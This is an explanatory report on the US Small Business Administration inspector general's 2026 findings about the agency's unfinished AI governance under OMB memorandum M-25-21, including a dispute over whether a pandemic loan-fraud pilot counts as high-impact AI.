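# The Small Business Administration's compliance with federal AI rules: the inspector general's 2026 findings

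## Who oversees the SBA, and what rules govern its use of AI?

On 28 September 2026 the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration (SBA) published a management advisory, a type of report that alerts an agency's managers to a problem. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the SBA was piloting several AI models but had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI, no active governance board and no process for identifying the uses with the most serious effects on people. The agency agreed with all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

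### What the SBA does, and who bears its mistakes

The SBA offers small businesses capital, advice and help in winning federal contracts. Most of the capital comes from private lenders. In the agency's main programme, 7(a), named after a section of the Small Business Act, a lender makes the loan and the SBA promises to cover part of the loss if the borrower defaults. This guarantee opens credit to businesses that cannot get it elsewhere. The SBA's portfolio of guaranteed loans stood at about $163 billion in June 2025, according to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) from the SBA's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The agency also lends its own money after disasters.

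The pandemic turned the SBA, a small agency, into one of the government's largest channels for emergency money. It guaranteed about $792 billion in loans to small businesses through the Paycheck Protection Program and lent to them directly through COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loans. Congress increased the SBA's funding from $715 million in fiscal year 2019 to $762 billion in 2020, while the agency's staff only about doubled between 2019 and 2021. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *SBA’s Office of Inspector General and Its Relationship with Congress* (2026). Large-scale fraud followed, and prosecutors have until at least 2032 to bring cases over the two programmes. Some of the loans will stay on the SBA's books for up to 30 years.

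An AI error in fraud detection could hurt a borrower most directly. Smith (2026), in *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud*, reported that by July 2026 the SBA had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over about $10 billion in suspected pandemic fraud. That is roughly $67,000 per borrower, so many are probably very small firms. It is unclear how many suspensions began with a software flag. But if one in a hundred were mistaken, for whatever reason, 1,500 borrowers would have to clear their names.

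In 2021 the SBA adopted a machine learning tool, which learns patterns from past data, to assess fraud risk when borrowers asked the government to forgive their Paycheck Protection Program loans. The tool automatically cleared applications it rated low-risk, so a mistake could cost taxpayers money instead of harming a borrower. The SBA has since dropped the tool. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned of both kinds of mistake in fraud checks on research grants in its May 2026 report, *AI in Small Business Contracting*. GAO attributed the risk to models trained on too little historical data or on skewed data. Models that examine loans could have the same weakness.

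In August 2023 the SBA took over from lenders the job of deciding which applicants were eligible for 7(a) loans. The OIG later found that the agency's screening skipped several basic requirements, including whether the business was in a foreign country. By the end of 2024 the SBA had paid out 73,302 loans, worth about $32 billion, that it had not fully screened. It handed the job back to lenders in June 2025. An error in central screening affects every loan in the programme rather than just one bank's loans, and a badly tested AI model would have the same effect.

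### The inspector general and GAO

The OIG is part of the SBA, but the Inspector General Act of 1978 gives it unusual protections. The President appoints the inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation. The inspector general reports to the SBA's administrator, who cannot dismiss the inspector general or block an audit or investigation. The agency must provide its records promptly. The inspector general hires staff, chooses which subjects to examine and can subpoena documents. The office has its own line in the federal budget, $37 million in fiscal year 2026. By law, it must keep both Congress and the administrator informed of serious problems and the progress in correcting them.

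The inspector general can only recommend changes, and the SBA's managers decide whether to make them. The office's leverage comes from publicity and from Congress, which can hold hearings, attach conditions to funding or pass a new law. Its duty to report to Congress therefore matters about as much as its power to inspect files.

The inspector general is independent of the SBA administrator but not of the White House. In January 2025 President Trump removed several inspectors general, including Hannibal "Mike" Ware, who had led the SBA's office since 2018 and throughout the pandemic lending. The current inspector general, William Kirk, took the oath on 6 January 2026. He had previously worked in the inspector general's offices of the Department of Education and the Environmental Protection Agency.

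In a message to Congress in April 2026, Kirk wrote that the inspector general's office was aligning its resources to support the SBA's "zero tolerance" stance on fraud. The office's investigations led to 83 indictments and 52 convictions in the six months to the end of March. It shared the aim of the SBA's fraud-detection pilot but objected in September to how the agency was handling it.

GAO does related work, but it belongs to the legislative branch and audits agencies across the government, often at the request of a member of Congress. Like the inspector general, it cannot compel the SBA to act. Its May 2026 report answered a request from two members of the House Committee on Small Business, Nydia Velázquez and Hillary Scholten. GAO interviewed officials at the SBA and four other agencies and convened 11 outside experts. Much of the report concerns what AI might do for small-business contracting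 and research grants throughout the government. Its only recommendation to the SBA was about the agency's duty to publish a yearly list of its AI uses. The inspector general, who oversees only the SBA, reviewed the agency's whole system for governing AI.

### From recommendation to closure

The OIG issues a recommendation in a report, and the SBA's managers reply in writing. The recommendation counts as resolved once the managers and the OIG agree on a corrective action, but it counts as closed only when the SBA has supplied evidence that it took the action. An agency can therefore have a resolved recommendation to convene a governance board and still have no functioning board. All six recommendations in the September advisory were already resolved when the OIG published it, as Bracken reported, and the OIG was still awaiting evidence for all six.

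The SBA's agreement is only as reassuring as its record of acting on OIG recommendations, which is fairly good on paper. According to the Congressional Research Service's yearly counts, the OIG issued 571 recommendations from fiscal year 2021 to 2025, and the SBA acted on 541. The 541 can include recommendations from earlier years, so this is not a completion rate, but it does suggest that the agency rarely ignores the OIG.

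The SBA's record on computer security is less reassuring. In Report 26-10, the SBA OIG made 17 new security recommendations while the agency was still working through 13 older ones. The OIG found that the SBA had defined its security policies but had not consistently put them into practice. In several of the AI recommendations, the OIG asks the SBA to write a document, and the agency could easily do so without consistently putting it into practice.

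In a verification inspection, OIG staff return to recommendations they have closed and check whether the agency carried them out. The OIG did this in *SBA's Desktop Loss Verification Process*, which followed up a fiscal year 2019 audit of how the agency verifies disaster losses. It found that the SBA had taken corrective action. However, the inspection came years after the audit, and an AI pilot can become a permanent system in far less time.

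GAO publicly tracks the status of its own recommendations and updates each entry when it has confirmed what the agency did. The web page for its May report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed the recommendation to the SBA as open that month.

### The federal rules on AI, 2020 to 2026

The rules repeatedly use the terms "AI use case" and "generative AI." An AI use case is a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve a decision or benefit the public. Use cases are defined by the job rather than the software, so scoring loan applications for fraud risk is one use case and answering staff questions with a chatbot is another. Generative AI creates text, images, audio or video when a user prompts it, while older kinds of AI mostly classify and predict, as in fraud scoring. Federal agencies' use of AI more than doubled from 2023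 to 2024, and GAO found that generative AI use at the agencies it studied grew about ninefold in that time.

The rules began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. It set principles for trustworthy AI in government and required agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. Two years later, Congress also required the lists by statute in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the annual defence bill. A new president therefore can't end the requirement by revoking the order; it stands until Congress changes the statute or it expires. GAO interprets the act as requiring the lists through 2027.

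The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, turned principles into detailed instructions in March 2024. Its memorandum M-24-10, issued under the Biden administration, called for agency governance boards and for chief AI officers, who are responsible for an agency's AI work. It also required safeguards for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the 2024 guidance as the first set of binding safeguards across the government.

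President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI after returning to office in January 2025. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of policy. The order directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to match, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. In a change of tone, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) presses agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles, but it keeps most of the earlier governance structure. Agencies still need a chief AI officer and a public list of AI uses, and the larger ones still need a governance board. OMB merged the two earlier categories of sensitive AI into one, called high-impact AI. This covers AI whose output is a principal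 basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to such uses or stop them.

OMB gave M-25-21 a broad scope. Even a very simple system can count as AI, and the rules still apply when a person is involved in the final decision. They don't cover software that only follows rules written by people, or common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors. OMB also stated that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a borrower whom a model wrongly flagged could not sue on the basis of M-25-21 alone. That leaves enforcement to OMB, SBA officials and, indirectly, the watchdogs.

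An agency that had followed M-24-10, the Biden-era memorandum, would already have had most of what M-25-21 requires, which weakens any defence that the SBA fell short because the rules changed. That defence still has some merit, because OMB had not yet said what would replace M-24-10 when the SBA paused all its AI uses in March 2025 to check them against the new president's orders. But OMB issued M-25-21 within weeks, nearly eighteen months before the inspector general's advisory.

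M-25-21 seems to have remained in force throughout. In early July 2026, when the White House's list of memoranda ran to M-26-15, it still included M-25-21 and showed no replacement. The evidence for later months is indirect. The Department of Homeland Security introduced a new AI directive in September 2026, the same month the inspector general faulted the SBA for falling short of M-25-21. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) notes that the directive's new passages on sharing code and models align with M-25-21, which suggests that the department still treated the memorandum as current. OMB has also issued rules on buying AI. M-25-22, published on the same day as M-25-21, covers AI purchases in general. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), issued in December 2025 as M-26-04, covers purchases of large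 language models, the systems behind chatbots.

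## What did the inspector general find, and how did the SBA answer?

In its September 2026 advisory, *SBA's Progress on Implementing Federal AI Requirements* (Report 26-15), the OIG compared the SBA's management of AI with OMB's requirements. OIG staff also spoke to SBA managers. In its annual report on the agency's most serious problems, *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the SBA in Fiscal Year 2026* (December 2025), the OIG had said that it planned to audit how the SBA carried out its AI plans. The OIG and the SBA disagreed about whether a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans counts as high-impact AI.

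Targeted News Service, which circulates government documents, issued a notice of the same advisory on 21 October, more than three weeks after the OIG published it. The notice misprinted "Progress" in the title as "Process."

### Six recommendations

The OIG credited the SBA with "initial steps" towards meeting OMB's requirements, Bracken reported. The SBA had published a two-year Open Data Plan in June 2025 and had a new chief AI officer by August. By December, its managers had told the OIG that they had formed an AI working group and a board. In March 2026, the agency published its first list of AI uses.

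The OIG's six recommendations cover what was still missing:

| Subject | Situation at the SBA | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Governance board | The board had not convened, and its charter was unfinished | Finish the charter and bring officials together to manage the work |
| AI strategy | Unfinished | Finalise and publish the strategy and compliance plans |
| Related policies | The OIG had said in December 2025 that staff needed more internal guidance | Create a process to evaluate and update policies on IT, data, privacy and cybersecurity |
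| Generative AI | No policy | Establish a policy that includes safeguards |
| List of AI uses | The published list left out the fraud pilot | Create and follow a process to collect all AI use cases, and update the list at least once a year |
| High-impact AI | No process for identifying it | Develop a process for identifying it |

The finding about the board is hard to reconcile with SBA officials' earlier statements. Officials told the OIG about a board in 2025, and in April 2026 they told GAO that an "AI Governance Council" and a Data Governance Board were piloting small projects. Yet in September the OIG found that the AI governance board had never met. The council may be a separate, lower-level group, or officials may have been describing a board that existed mostly on paper. Either way, the senior officials whom OMB expects to direct an agency's AI work were not meeting as a board while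 the pilots ran. The missing charter also matters because a charter normally settles who sits on a board and what it can decide, including whether it can stop a project.

An AI strategy is a public, agency-wide plan covering every kind of AI the agency uses or might use. A generative AI policy tells staff what they may do with tools such as chatbots, for example whether they may paste a borrower's tax return into one. The two are easy to confuse, and the subheading of Bracken's article combines them as "a generative AI strategy."

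The OIG noted in December 2025 that the last generative AI policy posted on the SBA's internal site had expired early that year. The agency seems to have gone about a year and a half without current rules for its staff. The missing policy is probably a more pressing problem than the late strategy, because an employee can misuse a chatbot on any working day, while the harm from a late strategy builds slowly. It also looks easier to fix, at least temporarily, since the SBA could have revised the expired policy.

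The OIG asked the SBA to "create and follow" a process for its list of AI uses. Following the process may be harder for the agency than creating it. SBA officials told GAO that they had introduced a central form for reporting AI uses in 2024, but the staff responsible for the list later left, and nobody had documented the main decisions or procedures. A new form could fail in the same way unless the SBA gives someone lasting responsibility for it.

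Several of the other recommendations depend on this one. The board cannot oversee an unreported pilot, and officials cannot assess whether it is high-impact. Even if the SBA had an excellent test for high-impact AI, an incomplete list could leave the most sensitive uses without safeguards.

### Risk rather than documented harm

The OIG warned that, without a comprehensive strategy and an active board, the SBA "could deploy or rely on AI tools without sufficient oversight, transparency, or safeguards." Bracken's account of the advisory includes no examples of a model wrongly flagging a borrower, or of a data leak or bad loan that the OIG traced to AI.

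In December, the OIG had written that the SBA could use AI to decide on loan guarantees, award grants or detect fraudulent applications. Those systems would draw on private financial information, and their results could affect applicants' credit records.

For most of the known pilots, the danger to the public still seems small. The SBA's published list contained seven uses, and officials told GAO in the spring that all seven had no end users and were far from full implementation. They concerned IT operations and cybersecurity, so they were very unlikely to have caused a borrower to be denied a loan. The fraud pilot, which was not on the list, seems riskier because its model could flag particular loans as fraudulent. The lack of documented harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the SBA had kept a full record of its AI uses and checked their results.

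The SBA's earlier experience supports the warning. In the same December report, the OIG said a contractor had built a model, apparently the fraud tool that the SBA adopted in 2021, to decide which loans needed further analysis before approval. The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The contractor trained it on 20,000 loans that people had reviewed by hand, and the SBA used it to assess 129,000 loans. The model included some factors that the contractor considered relevant, but neither GAO nor the OIG received a clear explanation of them. The SBA also left the model off its list of AI uses.

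Reviewers had marked only 275 of the 20,000 training loans, or about 1.4%, as needing further analysis. A model that flagged nothing would therefore have matched the reviewers on 98.6% of the loans while missing all 275. The OIG did not say that the contractor's model performed this badly, but a manager who saw only a high accuracy figure could not have ruled it out without asking how many of the 275 the model caught. An agency with a working governance system would have made someone responsible for asking that before it used the model on 129,000 loans.

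### The SBA's response

The SBA agreed with all six recommendations. In a letter to the OIG, its deputy chief information officer, Douglas Robertson, acknowledged that the agency had not completed every OMB requirement. He wrote that it was "actively working to establish and mature" its governance, policy and risk management structures. He added that the SBA wanted to support responsible adoption of AI while balancing innovation and operational needs with safety, privacy, security and public trust.

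Robertson's letter is a fairly full concession. Robertson did not argue that OMB's rules were unclear or did not apply to the SBA. But although the agency agreed to develop a process for identifying high-impact AI, its managers maintained that the fraud pilot was not high-impact. If the same managers design the process around their current reading of the rules, the SBA could carry out the recommendation and still not classify the pilot as high-impact.

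To explain the delay, SBA managers also told the OIG that over the past year they had concentrated on IT infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability, which would prepare the agency for more advanced tools. The OIG replied in the advisory that these investments were more likely to succeed with "appropriate governance over AI use" and full compliance with the federal requirements.

### Infrastructure first or governance first?

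The managers' argument has some force. AI tools have the weaknesses of the systems they run on, and the SBA's systems had serious ones. In late 2024 the OIG discovered that the agency had unknowingly let personal phones and computers access its data with only a username and password. Connecting an AI model to borrowers' financial records before fixing this would have been reckless. The SBA has since introduced multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, for more than 6,000 users.

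Some of GAO's outside experts also advised agencies to redesign their processes, including how they collect and store data, before adopting AI. SBA officials made a related point when they called the Open Data Plan a "fundamental precursor" to finishing the AI policy. A small agency with few technical staff cannot do everything at once, and its AI rules will be better if the people writing them know what data it holds.

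These are good reasons to delay putting AI into use, but much weaker reasons to delay governing the AI that the SBA was already testing. A board charter, a list of pilots and rules for chatbots need hardly any new equipment and mostly take the time of senior officials and lawyers. Engineers do most of the work on networks and cloud systems, so the SBA could largely have done both at the same time.

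The SBA itself had planned to update its AI policies before using the technology. In March 2025 it paused all its AI uses pending a management review and updated policies, but it started its seven pilots or pre-pilots in June, September and December of that year, before the updates were finished. In April 2026 officials were still updating the policies, and they told GAO that the pause remained in effect because the pilots had no end users yet.

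Small trials can help an agency learn what its rules should say. Officials told GAO that the projects were meant to test the security, value and performance of different AI capabilities. It was reasonable to start pilots before the strategy was complete, because a policy written without any such experience might forbid useful tools or miss real dangers. But a trial teaches an agency little unless someone does the basic governance work of deciding beforehand what would count as success and what would end the trial. The SBA could have begun with a complete list of pilots, a named official responsible for each one and temporary rules on generative AI, and left the full strategy until later. By September 2026, more than a year after the first pilots began, it still had neither a complete list nor a generative AI policy.

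The SBA's record on infrastructure is mixed as well. In its May 2026 report on computer security, SBA OIG found that the agency had improved in only one of ten areas, incident response, and had got worse in three. The next annual evaluation followed on 23 November. Bracken (2026), in *After gap in cyber risk tracking, SBA tells OIG it has replacement tool*, reported that the SBA had improved its contingency planning and its control over network access, and had kept the top rating for incident response. However, the agency had abandoned a planned system for tracking security risks, which it had expected to finish by 1 June, and was relying on manual processes instead. The OIG found that this contributed to delays in annual security assessments and to problems maintaining valid authorisations, the formal approvals that systems are safe enough to operate.

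The accounting firm KPMG carried out the evaluation for the OIG. It covered October 2025 to June 2026, much of the period in which SBA managers said they were putting infrastructure first. The evaluation measured security rather than cloud computing or network reliability, so the managers may be right about progress in those areas. But security is also one of the agency's technical foundations, so the evaluation weakens the idea that the SBA had put off governing AI to get those foundations in order.

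The abandoned system was meant to help officials track risks across the agency's computer systems. Robertson, again answering for the SBA, told the OIG that a replacement from the software company ServiceNow would hold the authoritative record of every authorisation and remind the people responsible when one was about to expire. The SBA needs much the same kind of record to govern its AI.

The SBA has made the opposite mistake before, buying technology without enough oversight. In March 2024 the OIG found that the agency was not enforcing its own IT management policies. Its governance board for software investments had not provided enough oversight, and the agency had not identified the purpose or expected benefits of some of the software. That November, GAO reported that the SBA had moved to a new system for contracting certification applications from small businesses without a plan for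 managing the system's cybersecurity risks. Neither case involved AI, but both support the OIG's claim that governance makes a technology investment more likely to succeed. They also suggest that the SBA had reason to set up its AI board early, regardless of OMB's requirement.

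## What must the governance board, the AI strategy and the generative AI policy contain?

When OMB issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, it gave agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board, 180 days to publish an AI strategy and a compliance plan, and 270 days to write a policy on generative AI. The compliance plan explains how the agency will meet OMB's rules.

Every agency must have a compliance plan and a generative AI policy. Only the 24 agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, a law that put a chief financial officer in each of the government's main agencies, must also have a governance board and an AI strategy. The SBA is one of the smaller agencies on that list, but it has the same four duties as the Department of Defense.

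| Item | Who owes it | Must it be public? | Time allowed | Deadline | Days late on 28 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance board | Chief Financial Officers Act agencies | No | 90 days | 2 July 2025 | 453 |
| AI strategy | Chief Financial Officers Act agencies | Yes | 180 days | 30 September 2025 | 363 |
| Compliance plan | All agencies | Yes | 180 days | 30 September 2025 | 363 |
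| Generative AI policy | All agencies | No | 270 days | 29 December 2025 | 273 |

The National Law Review gives the same calendar dates for the strategy and the generative AI policy. The last column shows each delay as of the day the OIG published its advisory. The SBA still had work to do on all four items then, so the final delays will be longer.

Of the three requirements, the SBA was latest in setting up the governance board, which is odd because the board requires the least writing. OMB asked agencies only to bring the right officials together.

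### The governance board

OMB requires the board's chair to be at the level of a deputy secretary, the second-in-command of a government department. The SBA has no deputy secretary, so its deputy administrator is presumably the nearest equivalent. The chief AI officer must be vice-chair. According to the SBA's web page on its digital policies, that is Hartley Caldwell, who is also the agency's chief information officer.

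The other members must cover IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. When a subject calls for it, the board must also include people such as staff from procurement, staffing and the office that will use the AI. It can consult outside experts.

Caldwell's two jobs make the choice of chair especially important. Caldwell's office probably runs most of the SBA's seven listed pilots, since they concern IT and cybersecurity, but as chief AI officer Caldwell also has to monitor whether the agency's AI follows the rules. OMB allows one person to hold both posts if they have significant expertise in AI. A working board would offset the overlap, because its chair would outrank Caldwell and several members would come from other offices.

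The official responsible for privacy may also work in Caldwell's office. The SBA's web page lists Robertson, Caldwell's deputy, as the agency's senior privacy official. But the entry may be out of date, because it also lists Robertson as the acting chief information officer.

OMB also lets agencies use an existing body as their AI board. The SBA's obvious candidate was its Business Technology Investment Council, which Caldwell's office leads jointly with the chief financial officer and which already oversees the agency's IT spending. The deputy administrator would have had to take over as chair for AI matters, and the council might have needed more members with legal, privacy and civil rights expertise. That would have been far less work than creating a new board, and the SBA could probably have done it in 90 days. But the council might not have been a strong overseer, since it is probably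 the body that the OIG criticised in 2024 for giving software investments too little oversight.

M-25-21 sets no minimum number of board meetings and does not mention a charter, so the OIG goes slightly beyond OMB's wording in recommending that the SBA finish the board's charter. The recommendation is still sensible, because without a charter the SBA could hold one meeting, report that it had convened the board and change nothing about how it runs its pilots.

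### The strategy and the compliance plan

An AI strategy has two main parts. The agency must describe the current and planned AI uses that matter most to its work. It must also assess its "AI maturity," meaning its capacity to adopt AI successfully and manage the risks, and explain how it will improve. OMB lists seven subjects for this second part:

- computing infrastructure for building, testing and monitoring AI
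- access to good data, with records of where the data came from
- the agency's general capacity for innovation
- tools for research and development
- the governance needed to manage risks, including those to security and privacy
- recruiting and training staff
- tracking future spending on AI

The strategy must follow OMB's template, and the public must be able to understand it. OMB does not say who should sign it.

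The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, covers all of this in five pages in *AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025). Perryn Ashmore was OPM's acting chief information officer, and the agency's director, Scott Kupor, issued the document in September 2025, the month it was due. The strategy lists uses such as sorting job descriptions, searching computer logs for signs of attack and answering staff questions about policy. It covers research by stating only that OPM does none of its own and relies on vendors' tools.

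The SBA could write something similar fairly quickly, at least about the uses it knows of, but it would struggle to describe its most important uses while its list of them is incomplete.

OPM's strategy also shows why a published document is weak evidence of careful management. OPM wrote that its strategy aligns with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked eight months earlier. The error is harmless, but it suggests that nobody checked the text closely against current policy. The SBA could likewise publish a strategy on time and learn little from writing it.

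The compliance plan has a firmer legal basis than most of M-25-21 because it rests on the AI in Government Act of 2020. Each agency must send its plan to OMB and post it online. The plan must cover how the agency will update any AI principles and guidelines it already has. An agency that neither uses AI nor expects to can instead post a written statement saying so, but the SBA could hardly do this while running AI pilots.

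Agencies must renew their compliance plans every two years until 2036, so the next plans are due around the end of September 2027. The SBA's missing plan should have covered the two years before then, and almost half of that time had passed when the OIG published its advisory. If the SBA takes another year to finish the missing plan, the next one will be due right away.

The SBA met a similar requirement under the Biden-era rules, posting its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) by early October 2024, so it had an earlier plan to revise. In September 2026, the AI section of its web page included its lists of AI uses but no strategy or new compliance plan.

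### The generative AI policy

OMB's instructions for the generative AI policy are one sentence long. The policy should set the terms of acceptable use for the agency's work and establish safeguards and oversight so that staff can use generative AI "without posing undue risk." OMB does not list forbidden uses, specify who must sign the policy or require the agency to publish it.

The SBA would have to decide which generative AI tools staff may use, what data they may enter, who must check the output before it reaches the public, and whom to tell when something goes wrong. OMB leaves these choices to each agency, which is reasonable because a rule that suits an office writing press releases would be too loose for one reading loan files.

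The SBA's one possible defence is that, read strictly, OMB's wording only recommends a generative AI policy, so missing the deadline breaks no rule. OMB says agencies "must" publish a compliance plan but "should" develop a generative AI policy.

This is not a strong defence. OMB lists the policy in its table of actions for every agency, with a 270-day deadline. It also states at the front of the memorandum that agencies "must establish clear expectations for their workforce on appropriate AI use." An agency could perhaps do that without a separate policy on generative AI, but the SBA's last known policy had expired and the OIG had found its staff short of guidance. The SBA accepted the recommendation, so it does not seem to have tried this argument.

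Agencies also had to review their existing policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy, and update them where necessary, by the same 270-day deadline. A generative AI policy depends partly on this work. For example, a rule that SBA staff may enter only "non-sensitive" data into a chatbot works only if the data policy makes clear which data are sensitive.

### How a chatbot for loan officers would get approved

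Each agency has to design its own steps for how the board handles a proposal, because M-25-21 does not prescribe them. At OPM, as Ashmore describes it, every proposed use goes through a central review for technical feasibility, risk and compliance. A project then moves from development to a pilot and then to full use, with new documents and another review at each stage. The board approves how the project will use data and how staff will limit the risks. OPM adds a project to its list of AI uses once it reaches the pilot stage, and a dashboard flags any system missing from the list.

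Suppose an SBA lending office wanted a chatbot for its loan officers. A simple version would answer questions about the 7(a) programme's rules. A more ambitious one would also read and summarise each applicant's file.

The office would start with a written request that names the purpose, the users and the data the chatbot needs. Security staff would examine where the system stores that data. Privacy staff and lawyers would ask whether the chatbot could access tax returns and what the vendor could do with them. OMB advises agencies to stop vendors from using agency data to improve their commercial products without express permission.

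Someone would also have to decide whether the chatbot was high-impact. A chatbot that only looks up rules probably isn't, but one whose summaries largely determine who gets a loan could be.

The office would then agree on a pass mark and test the chatbot, perhaps on 200 past questions whose answers the office already knew. Suppose the chatbot got 190 right, or 95%. The lending office might be delighted, because its officers would spend less time searching manuals. The lawyers might care more about the ten mistakes, especially if several would have led an officer to turn away an eligible business. Both reactions would be reasonable, and somebody would have to weigh them.

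Even without a board, specific officials would be responsible for many of the decisions. OMB wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risks of an AI use, and it encourages agencies to choose the person accountable for the results. For the chatbot, that could be the head of the lending office. Caldwell, as chief AI officer, would be responsible for the process that determines whether a use is high-impact. Other officials would decide whether the system was secure enough to operate. OMB treats that approval as separate from accepting the AI's risks, so the lending office could not use it as proof that the chatbot's answers were good enough.

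When offices disagree about whether to put the chatbot into use, no one is clearly responsible for deciding. The head of lending is responsible for loans but not for the agency's privacy or legal duties. The lawyers can object, but they are badly placed to judge how much the saved time is worth. On a working board, a chair senior to all of them could hear both sides and decide. If the board never meets, either the administrator, who also has to run the rest of the agency, must resolve the dispute, or the lending office and Caldwell's office can settle it between themselves.

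Ending a disappointing pilot raises the same problem. The staff who know the most about a pilot are often those who most want it to succeed, and they may keep asking for another few months. If the board reviewed every pilot on a fixed date, it could stop one without waiting for the pilot's team to give up.

### Was the "AI Governance Council" the missing board?

In April 2026, SBA officials speaking to GAO attributed pilots to an "AI Governance Council" and a Data Governance Board. Their account and the OIG's finding about the AI governance board could both be true.

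The council may have been the working group that managers mentioned to the OIG in 2025. Running pilots sounds like work for technical staff, which fits the officials' description fairly well. OPM's board, by contrast, reviews projects that other people run.

It is also possible that the council was an early form of the board. Its members might have started meeting before the SBA finished the charter or appointed a chair of the right rank. If so, the OIG could fairly have found that the board OMB required had not convened, even though some officials were meeting under a similar name.

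The Data Governance Board is a less likely candidate, because agencies usually have such boards to manage data generally. OPM (2024) kept its data and AI boards separate in its compliance plan for the earlier memorandum. Its chief data officer led the data board, while its deputy director was to lead the AI board, which would meet at least twice a year. The SBA could have given its data board responsibility for AI as well, but that board would still have needed a chair at the deputy administrator's level and members from all nine fields.

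The OIG's finding deserves more weight than the officials' statement because the OIG was comparing the SBA's governance with M-25-21, while GAO was examining the SBA's list of AI uses. GAO repeated what officials said about the council, but its report does not describe the council's members or powers. Bracken reported that the SBA also accepted a recommendation to finish the charter and bring officials together, which would make little sense if a proper board had already been at work.

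The SBA's web page weakly supports the same conclusion. In September 2026 it listed two governance boards on which the chief information officer sat, one for IT investments and one for the design of IT systems. It did not list an AI board, of which Caldwell should have been vice-chair. However, parts of the page were out of date, including a passage that still gave President Biden's revoked order as the reason for publishing a list of AI uses.

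No board of the kind OMB describes appears to have been operating when the OIG published its advisory. Nobody has published the council's membership or minutes, so it would be unfair to conclude that officials misled GAO. But if the council was a working group, staff were running pilots with no active AI board above them. One pilot that officials described to GAO tested whether AI could report fraud using data from SBA programmes, so the lack of a board may have affected more than routine IT projects.

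### Do these requirements slow useful adoption?

Critics of this kind of governance have a reasonable case. A small agency will find it hard to bring together people from nine fields, and a deputy administrator has little spare time. If the SBA's board met only twice a year and had to approve every tool, a proposal that just missed a meeting would wait about six months. By then the vendor might have replaced the model that staff had tested.

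Waiting to use AI also has drawbacks. SBA officials told GAO that staff draft some annual reports by hand and spend significant time getting other agencies to correct faulty data. Outside experts on GAO's panel thought AI could help with both. A person can easily catch an error in a first draft, so holding up a drafting tool for months of review could do more harm than good.

Some of GAO's evidence supports the complaint about process. Officials at one agency said approving new technology was very complex, and experts on the panel also considered it a barrier. One expert pointed out that there are no standard requirements for authorising AI tools, so different officials ask for different information.

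That evidence is mainly about security approvals, however, rather than governance boards. The same expert thought that decentralised decisions made the delays worse and that more centralised decisions could shorten them. A board could help by agreeing on one set of questions for every project, but it could lengthen the delays if it simply added more questions to those officials already ask.

OMB wrote M-25-21 partly in response to such complaints. It told agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to treat governance as a way to enable innovation. Agencies can therefore reuse existing boards, lower-level officials can accept risks, and the effort spent managing a risk should be in proportion to its size. The AI strategy is also largely a plan for removing barriers to adoption.

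The rules may not work as OMB intends, since an agency can turn almost any requirement into a bottleneck. OPM offers some evidence that governance and wide adoption can go together. By September 2025 it had a central AI board and had given generative AI assistants to all its "knowledge workers," broadly its office staff. But this is OPM's own account, and an assistant for office work carries less risk than a system used to judge loans.

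Supporters of governance also argue that it makes AI adoption last. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, says that risk assessments, lists of AI uses and ways for people to seek redress do a lot to build trust in government AI. Brookings argues that because successive administrations have kept much the same structure, an agency's governance work should keep its value when a new president takes office.

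The SBA's experience gives little support to critics who blame governance for delays in adopting AI. The agency lacked most of that governance, yet its pause on AI was still in effect after thirteen months. Missing policies were probably not the only cause, as SBA officials also complained of tight budgets and a shortage of technical staff. But the SBA had made updated policies a condition of using AI again, so writing them sooner would probably have sped up adoption.

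The critics' concern is a good reason to design the board carefully. The SBA could let staff use low-risk tools under standing rules and save the board's time for disputes, sensitive data and decisions about which pilots to expand or end. M-25-21 allows this, and even for high-impact AI, OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals when proposed uses are closely related and carry similar risks.

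## Should the loan-fraud pilot have been classed as high-impact?

An SBA pilot uses a model to look for fraud in pandemic loans. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) thinks the pilot is high-impact AI, but the SBA's managers disagree. If the OIG is right, the agency must test the model, assess its likely effects and give people a way to challenge its mistakes, unless an exemption applies.

The OIG probably has the better argument. OMB lists fraud detection among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, and the SBA does not seem to have rebutted that presumption in writing. But the managers could still be right that the pilot does not meet the definition of high-impact if investigators use the model only as a guide to where to look.

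### OMB's definition

In M-25-21, OMB defines high-impact AI by what officials do with its output. The output must be "a principal basis for decisions or actions," and those decisions or actions must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
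- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

A significant effect qualifies even if it is not legal or binding. OMB also wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis," so an output can count even when officials also rely on other evidence. OMB did not say how much weight makes a basis "principal."

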